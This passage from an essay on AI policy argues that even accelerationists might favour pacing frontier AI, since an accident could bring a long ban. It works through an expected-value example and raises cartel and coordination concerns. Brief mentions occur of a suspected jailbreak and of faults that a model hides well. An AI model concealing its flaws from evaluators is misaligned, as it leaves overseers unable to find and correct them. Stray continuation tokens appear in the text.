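Even someone who only wants AI to advance as fast as possible might favour pacing. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, an essay from outside both movements, Rao (2026) applies to AI the military saying "slow is smooth, smooth is fast", meaning that haste causes mistakes that lose more time than it saves.

In June, the government's order over a suspected jailbreak kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days. A disaster that killed people would probably bring a much longer ban. Progress writers know this pattern from nuclear power, where accidents helped turn the public against reactors for decades.

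Whether pacing saves time depends on how much it lowers the chance of an accident that leads to a ban. Suppose pacing slows AI by two months over the next year, and an accident would lead to a two-year ban. If pacing lowers the chance of an accident from 15% to 5%, it avoids an expected 2.4 months of ban, a net saving of 0.4 months. If it lowers the chance only to 10%, it avoids 1.2 months, a net loss of 0.8 months. Pacing breaks even if it lowers the chance by a little over eight percentage points.

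This case for pacing should appeal to progress writers because it requires no view about extinction or how much future generations matter. But it mainly supports preventing accidents that the public would notice, and it gives companies less reason to look for faults that a model hides well.

A company also gains little by following the advice if its rivals don't. It loses the two months, and a careless rival's accident could still trigger the ban for everyone. The companies would have to slow down together, but an agreement among competitors to limit their progress looks a lot like a cartel, and it would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Libertarians in the progress movement would be right to ask who sets the pace, and whether a new company would be allowed to exceed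 it.
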